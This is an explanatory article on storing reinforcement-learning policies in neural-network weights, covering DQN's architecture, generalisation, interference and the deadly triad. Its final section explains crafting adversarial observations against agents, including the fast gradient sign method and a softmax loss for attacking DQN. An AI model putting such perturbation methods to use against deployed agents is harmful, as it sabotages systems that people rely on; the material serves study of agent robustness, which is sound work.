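# Neural-network function approximation in reinforcement learning and its weakness to crafted inputs

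## What does it mean to store a policy in weights instead of a table?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by rewards instead of worked examples. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, computes those decisions. Researchers have trained such programs to play video games and Go, steer robots, and defend simulated computer networks.

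A neural network replaces the table because a program may face situations that usually far outnumber what a computer could list. The network is a formula that returns an answer for any input of the right shape, including inputs that never came up in training. This is very useful, but it also means that anyone who wants the program to fail can search for inputs on which the formula returns a bad answer.

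### The loop of observation, action and reward

The program that learns is the agent, and what it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, two paddles bat a ball across the screen and the agent moves the right-hand one. The agent receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 the rest of the time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that researchers usually use to run the game. The software is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It draws 60 frames a second and accepts 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with the button up or down.

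The state is the true condition of the environment at one moment. In Pong, that includes the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's direction and speed, the score, and anything else the console holds in memory. The observation is what the agent receives, which can omit parts of the state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the same frame can come from two states that call for different moves. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calls this perceptual aliasing. The standard remedy on Atari, which *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, is to give the agent its four most recent frames as one stack, so that motion appears as differences between frames. Much of the literature then calls the stack "the state" and writes it as s. This does little harm until somebody tampers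 with the stack, which changes the agent's observation while the true state stays the same.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 for winning counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

A policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One common way to get a policy is to estimate Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, and the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. For example, a trained network playing Pong gives all the actions Q-values around 0.7 while the ball is still on its way, because there is time to recover from any of them. A little later, when only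 an upward move will reach the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" drops to about −0.9, close to the reward of −1 for losing the point.

### Filling in a table

A tabular method stores a separate number for every state and action. For Pong one can picture a spreadsheet with a row for each state and 18 columns, full of zeros at the start. Q-learning, the best-known method for filling it in, changes one cell after every step. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The update is

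Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and α (alpha) is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the present estimate. The update closes a fraction α of that gap.

Suppose the cell for "up" holds 0.50, the move earns no immediate reward, and the highest value in the next state's row is 0.70. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.693, and with α = 0.1 the cell moves from 0.50 to about 0.519. The target contains another estimate from the same table, a practice called bootstrapping. Over repeated visits, this spreads the effect of a scored point backwards, first to the cells just before it and then to earlier ones, until the value of hitting the ball reflects a point scored many frames later. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks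 at a suitable rate, the cells converge to the correct Q-values.

Updating one cell of a table leaves every other cell unchanged. This makes a table easy to reason about but slow to fill, because what the agent learns in one state does not carry over to another, even if the two differ by only one pixel of ball position. The row for a state the agent has never visited still holds its initial zeros.

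The number of rows in a table also grows quickly. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) simulates an attacker and a defender on a computer network of only four components. Each component has four attack scores and five defence scores, each a whole number from 0 to 9, so a state consists of 36 digits and there are 10^36 possible states. (The paper's formula would give 10^80 because it multiplies the numbers of attack and defence scores where it should add them.) Hammar and Stadler judged a table impractical and used a neural network as a more compact representation.

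An agent could work out each move by looking ahead instead of storing a policy. Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Atari, using the emulator as a perfect model of the game. Exhaustive search is infeasible because, with 18 actions and 60 frames a second, looking one second ahead takes about 10^75 simulated steps. A selective search did very well, scoring 290,700 on Asterix, where the best learning agent they tested, which did not use a neural network, scored 987. But each choice took on the order of 15 seconds, and the method needs a copy of the game to experiment on. With a stored policy, the agent does this work in advance and can then choose an action in a fraction of a frame.

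### Replacing the cells with shared numbers

Function approximation computes values from a shared set of adjustable numbers instead of looking them up. Those numbers are the weights, w, and the notation changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a; w). In practice s now stands for the observation, since that is all the network receives. The learning rule keeps its shape:

w ← w + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

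The last factor is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast Q(s, a; w) rises as that weight rises. Weights with a stronger influence on the estimate change more.

A table is a special case of this rule. If every cell has its own weight, the gradient is 1 for the cell being updated and 0 for the rest, and the rule reduces to the Q-learning update above. In a neural network, the gradient is spread over many weights, each of which also helps compute the values of other observations. Correcting the estimate for one frame of Pong therefore changes the estimates for many other frames. The goal of training is for most of those changes to be improvements.

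Before neural networks were used on Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues multiplied hand-designed features by weights and added up the results. Their simplest scheme divided the screen into a 16 × 14 grid of tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another scheme read the console's memory directly, taking every bit and every pair of bits as a feature. The agent with access to memory did not come out ahead overall. It scored 44 points on Boxing against 16 for the best screen-based agent, but only 304 on Zaxxon against 3,365. The memory holds the facts about the game, but in a form from which a weighted sum cannot easily extract them, so what an approximator can do depends on how its input is laid out as well as on how much information the input contains.

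Weights can also store a policy directly, without Q-values. Hammar and Stadler's network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarding actions more likely. Neither design stores the policy as a list, so one has to run the calculation to find out what the agent would do in a given situation.

### The weights of the deep Q-network

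The deep Q-network, or DQN, made this approach famous. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the first version and covered seven games. In 2015 DeepMind followed with a larger version that used the same architecture for 49 games and played at a level comparable to a professional games tester. Researchers still use the 2015 network as a standard test case, and it is small enough that its weights can be counted by hand.

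The input starts as colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels. Preprocessing converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to 84 × 84 and stacks the latest four, which gives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The agent chooses an action once every four frames, 15 times a second, and the emulator repeats that action in between.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up, lists the layers of the 2015 network, which it reused unchanged. The first three are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A filter in the first layer covers 8 × 8 pixels in all four frames, so it has 256 weights, plus a constant called a bias. It moves four pixels at a time, which gives (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction. The layer has 32 such filters,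 so it passes a 20 × 20 × 32 block of numbers to the next layer. Between layers the network sets negative numbers to zero, because otherwise the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

| Layer | Make-up | Output | Weights, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8 × 4, step 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4 × 32, step 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
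| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64, step 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units with 3,136 inputs each | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 18 units with 512 inputs each | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | | 1,693,362 |

At four bytes per parameter, the entire agent fits into 6.8 megabytes. A version only for Pong can drop the joystick inputs that have no effect in the game and keep six outputs, which lowers the total to 1,687,206 parameters. Other counts may refer to the 2013 network, whose first layer has 16 filters instead of 32.

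Almost 95 per cent of the weights are in the fully connected layer. The convolutional layers have few weights because each filter uses the same ones at every position. If each of the first layer's 12,800 outputs had its own weight for each of the 28,224 inputs, that layer alone would need about 361 million weights instead of roughly eight thousand. Sharing weights builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the screen is worth detecting in another, which is reasonable for a ball that can appear anywhere.

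The 18 outputs are the Q-values of the 18 actions. Some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the picture and needed a separate run for each action. DQN takes only the picture, so it can choose a move by running once and picking the action with the largest output.

### How many observations there are

Each of the 28,224 numbers in the input can take 256 levels of grey, so there are 256^28,224 possible inputs, or about 10^67,970. A table with one row for each could not be built, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Storing the policy in 1.69 million weights therefore looks like an enormous compression.

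The comparison is correct, but it overstates the network's advantage over a table because nearly all of those arrays are random noise that no Atari game will ever draw. A better count uses the console's working memory, which Bellemare and colleagues give as 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. That allows 2^1,024 configurations, about 10^308. *An Atari Model Zoo* treats these bits as the "true underlying state", which is nearly right. The Arcade Learning Environment also records registers and address counters when it saves a game, so a complete description takes somewhat more than 1,024 bits.

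The game program does not change, so a given state and sequence of joystick inputs always produce the same pictures. A stack of four frames depends on the state at the earliest frame and the inputs in the three gaps that follow. With 18 choices in each gap, there are 5,832 input combinations for each starting state, which puts the upper limit at about 10^312 reachable stacks. If the registers added as many bits again as the memory itself, a very generous allowance, the limit would rise to about 10^620, and reachable stacks would still make up less than one in 10^67,000 of the possible arrays.

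Pong falls far below even the lower ceiling. If each paddle can be at 210 heights, the ball can be on any of the 33,600 pixels, and each score runs from 0 to 21, there are roughly 7 × 10^11 different pictures. There are fewer than 10^48 stacks of four, even if any picture could follow any other. A disk could hold a table of 7 × 10^11 rows, but filling it is harder. At the emulator's top speed of 6,000 frames a second, drawing each picture once would take nearly four years, and Q-learning needs many visits to each cell. So for a simple game, the size of the table is a weaker reason to use weights than the time needed to fill it and the need to choose actions in states whose rows are still empty.

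The network's architecture has no mechanism for distinguishing arrays that the game can draw from arrays that it cannot. Given an array of static, the network still returns 18 Q-values, and the agent moves its paddle according to the largest. Training directly constrains the outputs only for frames that the agent encounters. For the rest of the 10^67,970 arrays, the outputs are whatever the weights happen to produce.

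### How few policies the weights can express

A deterministic policy assigns one of 18 actions to every possible observation, so there are 18^N policies for N observations. With N at 10^67,970, the number of digits in 18^N is itself a 67,971-digit number. The network's 1,693,362 weights, at 32 bits each, have at most 2^54,187,584 different settings, a number with about 16.3 million digits. Many of those settings yield the same policy, since swapping two of the 512 hidden units together with their connections does not change the network's output. Training can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible policies.

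Even if we count only observations that can really occur, there are vastly more possible policies than weight settings, so the network cannot represent most of them. Pong alone has 7 × 10^11 possible single pictures, and the number of possible policies over them has around 900 billion digits.

The counting argument shows only that the weights cannot set the action for each observation independently. Fixing the action for one observation constrains the actions for others. This does not prove that the network is too small to play well. Almost all possible policies send the paddle up in one frame and down in a nearly identical one for no reason, and nobody would want to store them. A good Pong policy is very regular, so it can fit into much less space. It is still an open question whether the constraints between observations are to blame when an agent fails.

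### The vocabulary of attacks

A crafted input, which most papers call an adversarial example, is an observation designed to make the agent act badly. Usually the attacker slightly alters a real observation before it reaches the agent. This changes the numbers that enter the network but not the state of the game, so the ball is still heading for the lower corner.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, under a stated measure of size. One common measure is the greatest change to any single pixel. Under this measure, a budget of one grey level lets the attacker make each pixel one step lighter or darker, or leave it unchanged. Another measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many.

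Even if an attacker can change each of the 28,224 pixels by only one grey level, a single stack of frames has up to 3^28,224 neighbours, or about 10^13,466. It still has at least 10^8,496 when every pixel is already pure black or pure white and can move in only one direction. Both figures far exceed the roughly 10^312 stacks that the console could draw. Almost every array the attacker can reach from a given stack of Pong frames is therefore one that the game would never produce.

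Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each Q-value. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has to work from the agent's actions or from a substitute network trained for the purpose.

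## How can so few weights handle observations never met in training?

A network computes its values from shared weights, so training on one observation also changes its values for observations the agent has never met, and surprisingly often improves them. Generalisation, which means acting sensibly on observations that did not occur in training, is a side effect of this sharing, since the learning rule contains no term for it. The sharing helps only where observations that rely on the same weights also have similar correct values.

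### One update, several values

The effect is easiest to see with two weights. Suppose each observation has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the value of some fixed action is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The three observations are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of features, so the learning rule becomes w ← w + α × error × x.

The agent now makes one update on A, with a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1. This changes the weights by (0.1, 0), so every value that depends on w₁ also changes.

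| Observation | Features | Change with shared weights | Change in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

This can happen even if the agent has never met B. If both weights start at zero and the agent repeats the update until its estimate for A reaches the correct value of 1, its estimate for B ends up at 0.8. Suppose B is a Pong frame with the ball slightly lower than in A. If B's correct value is also 0.8, the agent has the right estimate without any experience of B. But if the lower ball slips under the paddle and the correct value is −1, the estimate is off by 1.8, whereas a table that still held its initial zero for B would be off by only 1.

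Two weights also cannot fit three arbitrary values. Once A and C have values a and c, B's value must be 0.8a + 0.6c. Training on more data about B can change B's value only by also changing the value of A or C.

### The same calculation in a network

In a network, a small update on observation x and action a changes the value of another pair, x̄ and ā, by approximately

α × error × ∇Q(x̄, ā) · ∇Q(x, a)

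The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In the two-weight example, the inner products of A with A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, which give the changes in the table above. Researchers call this inner product the neural tangent kernel. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when it is high, an update for one pair can substantially change the estimate for the other. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) treats it as a measure of how similar two inputs are for the network.

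The network learns that similarity in training, whereas people chose the features of A, B and C by hand. In DQN, the last layer's features for a frame are the outputs of 512 hidden units, which the earlier layers compute with weights that keep changing during training. Two frames that look alike to a person may have quite different features, and the reverse can also happen.

Each action has its own 512 weights in the last layer. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer that the network generalises mainly across states for the same action. They treat the values of different actions as uncoupled. This is a simplification because an update also changes the earlier layers, which all the actions share.

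Convolution applies the same filter weights across the screen, so correcting a filter while the ball is near the top also changes its response to a ball near the bottom. The agent can therefore detect a ball in a place where it has never appeared. Choosing how to respond is harder because the last convolution outputs a 7 × 7 grid, and the fully connected layer has separate weights for every cell. What the agent learns about a ball in one cell does not automatically apply to the next. Away from the edges, shifting the whole picture by eight pixels moves the contents of the grid by one cell, but smaller shifts change the numbers in less regular ways.

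### How DQN trains

Because observations share weights, the order of the training data matters. Repeated updates on nearly identical frames push the shared weights in one direction and change unrelated values too. DQN limits this during training with a replay memory and a target network. The settings below come from a fairly standard version of DQN used for a large set of experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018).

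1. The agent receives a stack of four frames and picks the action with the highest Q-value. One per cent of the time it picks at random instead, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay memory, which holds a million of them. Rewards larger than 1 or smaller than −1 count as 1 or −1.
3. After every four actions it draws 32 transitions from the memory at random.
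4. For each of these it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻). The weights w⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network in training. If the game ended at s′, the target is just r.
5. It takes one gradient step to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a; w))², the temporal-difference loss, treating y as a fixed number.
6. After every 2,500 actions it copies the current weights w into w⁻.

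Random draws break up the runs of similar frames. *Deep Q-learning* (2022) notes that this also lets the agent use standard methods for learning from labelled examples, which assume that the examples are independent. The memory also reduces the amount of new data the agent needs, because with 32 draws for every four new transitions, the agent uses each transition about eight times on average before discarding it. Without the target network, each update to Q(s, a) could immediately shift the target too, because s and s′ are usually neighbouring frames with similar features.

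### How much play an agent needs

DQN learned slowly by today's standards. It trained on 200 million frames for each game, or about 39 days of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that DQN's human-normalised scores on 26 games that later researchers adopted as a benchmark had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1.

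The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent plays for 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first to beat the human reference on both mean and median score within this limit. It used one five-hundredth of DQN's data.

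Some later agents learn a model of the game. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, trained a network to predict the next state and reward, then used it to search through possible futures before choosing each action. *Simulus* (2025) also uses a learned model. Others work without one. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), known as BBF, uses a larger network, periodically resets some of its weights, and makes up to eight updates per action, where DQN makes one for every four actions. The agent of Chen and colleagues averages the estimates of several networks. The table includes the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because a few easy games can dominate an ordinary mean.

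| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.959 | – | – |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 1.904 | 1.160 | – | 14 |
| BBF | 400,000 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 | 2.428 | 1.286 | – | 15 |
| Simulus | 400,000 | – | – | 0.990 | 13 |
| Chen and colleagues | 400,000 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | 14 |

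EfficientZero V2 still has the highest mean and median in this group, but its results are very uneven. It scored 400 on Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5, but 0 on Freeway, where the human scored 29.6, and about 100 on Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human reference comes from people with only two hours of play, so "superhuman" here does not mean better than an expert. Without the two-hour limit on data, scores go much higher. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) reached an interquartile mean of 7.6 on 60 games with a descendant of DQN trained on a desktop PC.

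BBF has about 39 million weights, roughly 23 times as many as DQN, so fewer weights do not account for the savings in data. Adding still more can help or hurt, depending on how they are arranged. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) enlarged BBF in two ways. Widening its single network to about 210 million weights lowered the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.72. Training five networks of the original size (about 195 million weights in total) and averaging their estimates raised it to 0.96. All three agents made two updates per action to save computing time, so BBF scores lower here than in the table. The five networks took about eight times as much computing time as BBF, and the widened network took 14 times as much.

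An agent can also get its regularities from a source other than play. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes a short program to play each game and revises it based on the results. Its Pong program scored +18 after 25,312 steps, while the strongest conventional baseline, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used 20 million. That comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, since EfficientZero V2 reached 20.8 on Pong with 100,000 actions.

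### When sharing does harm

When an update on one observation improves the estimates for others, researchers call it generalisation. When it makes them worse, they usually call it interference. Both come from the same inner product of gradients. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes interference as one state's update influencing the network's output at other states too much, and links it to unstable training.

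Keeping the inner products between different observations small reduces interference, but a network in which they were all zero would behave like a table and could not generalise at all. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) found signs of this trade-off in temporal-difference learning, where lower interference went with a larger gap between performance in training and on new data. In supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers, lower interference went with a smaller gap.

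Chen and colleagues describe how interference can reinforce itself. Suppose action a earns a positive reward in s and leads to the similar state s′. Because the weights are shared, the update raises both Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a). This makes a more likely to be the highest-valued action in s′. If it is, the next target for Q(s, a) includes the inflated Q(s′, a), which raises Q(s, a) again. If the agent replays only this transition, the estimate rises towards r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once.

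The evidence comes from the Atari game Alien, where the highest-valued next action was unusually often the one just taken. This alone is weak support, because the best action is often the same in two neighbouring frames. A more direct test added a constraint that weakens the loop. The constraint clearly improved scores on Alien but made little difference on Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout, where the agent sometimes did slightly better without it. The loop may therefore matter mainly in games with frequent rewards.

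Sharing can also mislead an agent whose estimates are exact everywhere it goes. Young and Sutton (2020) give a small example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. From the start, an agent can go left through states L1 and L2, earning 1 and then −1, or right through R1 and R2, earning −1 and then 3. Going right is better because it earns 2 in total, while going left earns 0. The approximator has only two numbers for these four states. L1 and R2 share one, and L2 and R1 share the other.

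If the agent starts by going right, it correctly learns a value of 2 for R1 and 3 for R2. Because L1 shares its number with R2, L1 now also has a value of 3, which is higher than R1's, so the agent switches to the left. There it correctly learns 0 for L1 and −1 for L2. Learning L2's value also changes R1's to −1, so the agent never switches back. It ends up with the worse policy even though it had tried the better one and valued it correctly. The agent fails because it chooses its actions partly by the values of states that its current policy does not visit. This happens even without bootstrapping, since all the learned values are true sums of rewards.

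### The deadly triad

Shared weights can also make the estimates grow without bound when function approximation and bootstrapping are combined with off-policy data, in which states occur with different frequencies than they would under the policy being learned. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate it with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. The example has two states and one weight, w. The first state's feature is 1 and the second's is 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0. Both correct values are therefore 0, which the approximator can represent exactly when w is 0.

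Suppose the agent updates only the first state. The target is γ × 2w, the present estimate is w, and the gradient is 1, so

change in w = α (2γw − w) = α (2γ − 1) w

Whenever γ is greater than 0.5, this moves w away from zero. If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the target is 1.98, the error is 0.98, and the update raises w to 1.098. This also raises the second state's value from 2 to 2.196, which raises the target to about 2.17. The target rises by 0.194 and the estimate by only 0.098, so the error grows. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500.

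Removing any one element of the triad stops the growth. In a table, the second state would keep its value of 2, and the first would settle at 1.98, which is wrong but stable. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, 0, and w would shrink to 0. On-policy data would also help. If the second state leads back to itself, an agent following its own policy would spend nearly all its time there. Each update there changes w by −4α(1 − γ)w, a small pull towards zero. With γ = 0.99, it takes about two dozen such updates to cancel one update on the first state, and the agent would make them.

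The first state's gradient has an inner product of 1 with itself and 2 with the second state's gradient, so an update to the first state's value changes the second's by twice as much. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) likewise identifies the size of such cross-terms as one of two properties that matter for stability in networks. The theory remains incomplete because the usual assumptions behind the neural tangent kernel do not fit reinforcement learning. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) reports stable learning from a version adapted to reinforcement learning, with mathematical guarantees for finite sets of states and actions.

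DQN has all three elements of the triad. It uses a network, its targets contain other estimates, and its memory holds transitions from older policies. To measure how often this combination causes divergence, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. With rewards limited to 1 and γ = 0.99, no correct Q-value can exceed 100, so they counted any run with an estimate beyond that as "soft divergence".

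None of the roughly 57,000 runs diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common, and its frequency depended strongly on how the targets were computed. When the network computed its targets from its own current weights, 61 per cent of runs showed soft divergence. With double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value, the figure was about 10 per cent. Standard DQN, which uses the target network for both steps, was also among the more stable variants.

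The other settings mostly behaved as the theory of the triad predicts. For the variant without a target network:

- Adding up ten real rewards before bootstrapping, instead of one, cut soft divergence from 94 to 21 per cent.
- Replaying transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised it from 52 to 77 per cent.
- Using a larger network raised it from 53 to 67 per cent.

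The larger networks played better. The researchers had expected them to play worse, because they reasoned that a network with more weights should behave more like a table.

Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. A similar pattern appears in the two-state example when the approximator has a second adjustable number, as the values grow rapidly at first and then converge to zero. Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, although some played well with values around 1,000, presumably because the best action still had the highest estimate. The experiment shows that the triad rarely makes training fail completely in conventional DQN-style agents. It does not rule out divergence in longer runs, since each run covered only a tenth of DQN's original training.

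### Levels the agent has never played

Atari scores are weak evidence of generalisation, because the agent is trained and tested on the same game with the same layouts. To measure generalisation, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level from any random seed. The character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and was then tested on levels it had not played.

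The experiment compared two networks. One has the same three convolutional layers as DQN but is trained with PPO instead of Q-learning. The other, from an agent called IMPALA, is deeper. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training levels | DQN-style network: training | DQN-style network: new levels | IMPALA network: training | IMPALA network: new levels |
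|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 CoinRun levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but failed on a third of new ones, so much of what they had learned applied only to the training set. The DQN-style network needed about 16,000 levels to close most of the gap, while the IMPALA network nearly did so with 4,000. Both networks had the same levels to learn from, so the amount of data only partly explains how well they generalized. Architecture also affects which observations share an update, and the deeper IMPALA network's way of sharing updates evidently suited CoinRun better.

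The number of levels needed also varies with the game. In a maze game from the same study, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2 per cent of them but only 87.5 per cent of new ones. It needed 128,000 training mazes to solve 99 per cent of new ones. Generalisation across levels remains difficult in more recent work. On Procgen, a later collection of games with generated levels, Chen and colleagues trained on 200 levels per game and averaged 0.40 on unseen levels, where 1 is the top of each game's range. The PPO baseline averaged 0.33.

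### Average performance and worst-case performance

Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator and averaged each result over 10,000 episodes. The 98.3 per cent in the table therefore estimates how often the agent succeeds on a level from that generator, and ordinary generalisation is measured by this kind of average.

Worst-case reliability depends on the lowest return over all inputs an attacker could choose. A high average return sets no lower limit on that return, because failures that are rare under the generator can still be easy to find by searching. The attacker can also use inputs that do not come from the generator. An altered Pong frame may call for the same move as the original, but nothing in the training procedure above ensures that the shared weights will produce that move.

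## How does a tiny change to an observation alter the agent's action?

A tiny change to an observation can alter the agent's action because a network adds up contributions from thousands of pixels, and an attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one. Each change has little effect alone, but when they all favor a worse action, their combined effect can exceed the difference in value between that action and the one the agent would have taken. The attacker finds the right direction for each pixel using the same kind of gradient that trained the network, but calculated for the pixels instead of the weights.

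### Many small pushes in one direction

The simplest case is an agent that scores an action with a weighted sum, w · x, where x lists the 28,224 pixel values in a stack of frames, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a change η (eta) to the stack, and no pixel may move by more than the perturbation budget ε. The score then changes by

w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Each term is as large as possible when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best change is therefore

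η = ε sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

If all the weights have the same size, m, and differ only in sign, an aligned change with ε = 0.001 across 28,224 pixels shifts the score by 0.001 × 28,224 × m, or about 28.2m. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of the shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. It is 0.001 × √28,224 × m, or about 0.17m. The aligned change is therefore 168 times as strong, although both alter every pixel by the same amount.

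| Largest change to a pixel | Shift with aligned signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28.2m | 0.17m |
| 0.0039 (one of 255 grey steps) | 110.7m | 0.66m |
| 0.01 | 282m | 1.7m |

An agent can play normally on a noisy picture and still fail on one with a much fainter crafted change. The difference grows with picture size, since doubling the width and height quadruples the crafted change's effect on the network's output but only doubles the effect of random noise.

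The agent compares scores, so the attacker has to change the gap between two of them. If the scores are weighted sums, the gap is too. In the Pong position where only an upward move will reach the ball, suppose "up" is worth 0.7 and "down" −0.9, a gap of 1.6. At ε = 0.001, the attacker can close this gap if the gap's weights have an average size of 0.057. Changing a single pixel from black to white would close the gap only if that pixel had a weight of 1.6.

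Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum, so the calculation is exact. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits altered with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits easy for a person to read. The model has no hidden layers, so the weakness does not require depth.

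### From a weighted sum to a network

DQN sets negative numbers to zero between layers, so its output is not simply a weighted sum of the pixels. For any given stack of frames, some hidden units are at zero and the rest pass their numbers on. As long as a change to the pixels switches no unit on or off, the network behaves exactly like a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are the gradient with respect to the pixels, which can be computed with one backward pass through the network.

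The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear rule to this gradient:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is a loss, which rises as the network puts less probability on the correct answer. An image classifier's loss uses the correct label, but an agent has no list of correct actions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that a trained agent plays well and treated its preferred action as the correct one.

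DQN poses a further difficulty. It picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a very small change to a pixel almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient of the choice itself is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and used the loss

J = −log p(a*), where p(a) = e^Q(x, a) / Σ e^Q(x, b)

The sum runs over all actions b, and a* is the action the agent prefers. Only the attacker uses these probabilities.

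If "up" and "down" were the only actions in the Pong example, their probabilities would be about 0.83 and 0.17. The gradient of J would be 0.17 times the gradient of Q(down) − Q(up), so it would have the same signs as the linear rule gives for closing the gap. With more actions, the attack lowers the preferred action's value relative to a weighted average of all the values. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest value, which may be nearly as good as the original.

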